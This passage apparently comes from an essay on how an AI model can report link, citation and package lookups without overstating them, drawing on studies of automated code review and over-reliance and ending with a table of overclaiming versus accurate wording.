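When the assistant judges facts or the quality of an answer, it seems worth having a paid rater give a first score, read the results, and then revise the score. The developer can store both scores and count how often raters changed a wrong judgement to a right one after reading the results, and how often they did the reverse. With only the final score, nobody can tell whether the rater already agreed with the assistant or deferred to it.

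Holding back results until the reviewer has formed her own judgement makes less sense for links and package names, because she could only guess whether an address works. It also suits an ordinary user badly, since she reads to get an answer and may act on it before she reaches the end. A late warning about an invented trial could then harm her more than an early one that slightly biases her opinion. An assistant can reasonably show failed lookups at once and hold back only its judgements about truth until the reviewer has formed her own.

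### How programmers respond to automated comments

Many programmers already use an assistant that comments on their code. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a tool that uses AI agents to review proposed changes to software. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. The accepted share had grown since the tool's release.

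Developers' reasons for rejecting reviews differed by subject. They rejected 35.8% of the reviews about functional defects as invalid. For reviews about maintainability, the most common reason was that the suggestion didn't fit the project's coding style. A component check avoids most objections about style because it reports only whether a function exists. It can still produce invalid warnings, and if most warnings are wrong, programmers can reasonably ignore them.

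These figures show what developers did with the reviews, but not whether the reviews were right. Developers sometimes reject a correct warning or close a comment without fixing anything, and applying a suggested edit doesn't necessarily repair the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point about figures such as the 73.8% of automated comments that counted as resolved at the company Beko.

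When a check is a lookup, the assistant can repeat it to find out whether the fault is fixed. If the programmer changes `separator` to `sep`, a type checker can confirm that the call now matches the function's signature. If she dismisses the warning without changing the code, the assistant should record the dismissal and not count the fault as fixed.

### Does a 404 need the same caution?

Reporting that an address returns 404 differs from judging that a sentence is false, so the experiments on over-reliance may not apply to it. Jain and colleagues' workers often knew or could find out something that the assistant had got wrong, and its verdict led them away from a right answer. A reviewer can't tell by looking at a web address whether the page exists, so the report doesn't replace anything she already knew. If she doubts it, she can click the link, whereas checking a judgement about a sentence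 means doing the research again. The report also leaves the decision to her, because the assistant has, in Irons and colleagues' terms, gathered information without recommending what to do with it.

The argument for caution is that people draw conclusions that a lookup doesn't justify. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues noticed broken links and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. The suspicion was reasonable, but a claim beside a dead link can still be true.

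A working link can also mislead people. Irons and colleagues found that participants trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the paragraphs. But those who read explanations reported more trust in the AI that had produced the facts, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Successful link checks might likewise make a reviewer trust the unchecked sentences around the links.

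Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the display. Reporting a failed lookup needs less caution than judging whether a claim is true, because the reviewer can easily correct the report if it is wrong. Reporting a pass needs more caution, because it gives her no reason to look again. The wording should therefore state only what the assistant did.

| Result of the lookup | Wording that goes too far | Wording that fits the result |
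|---|---|---|
| 404, and no archived copy | "Invented source" | "No page at this address today, and no saved copy in the Wayback Machine" |
| The page loads | "Verified" | "Page found; we did not compare it with the claim" |
| 403 | "Broken link" | "The site refused our request; try opening it yourself" |
| The DOI belongs to another paper | "Fake citation" | "This DOI leads to a different paper", with that paper's title |
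| The package exists | "Safe to install" | "Found on PyPI; last release 2012" |

Developers can test whether wording such as "Page found" works by showing two groups of reviewers the same answer, with that label beside the links for only one group. One of the links would lead to a real page that contradicts the sentence citing it. If the group that saw the label accepted that sentence more often, the label would be raising trust in a claim that the assistant had never checked.
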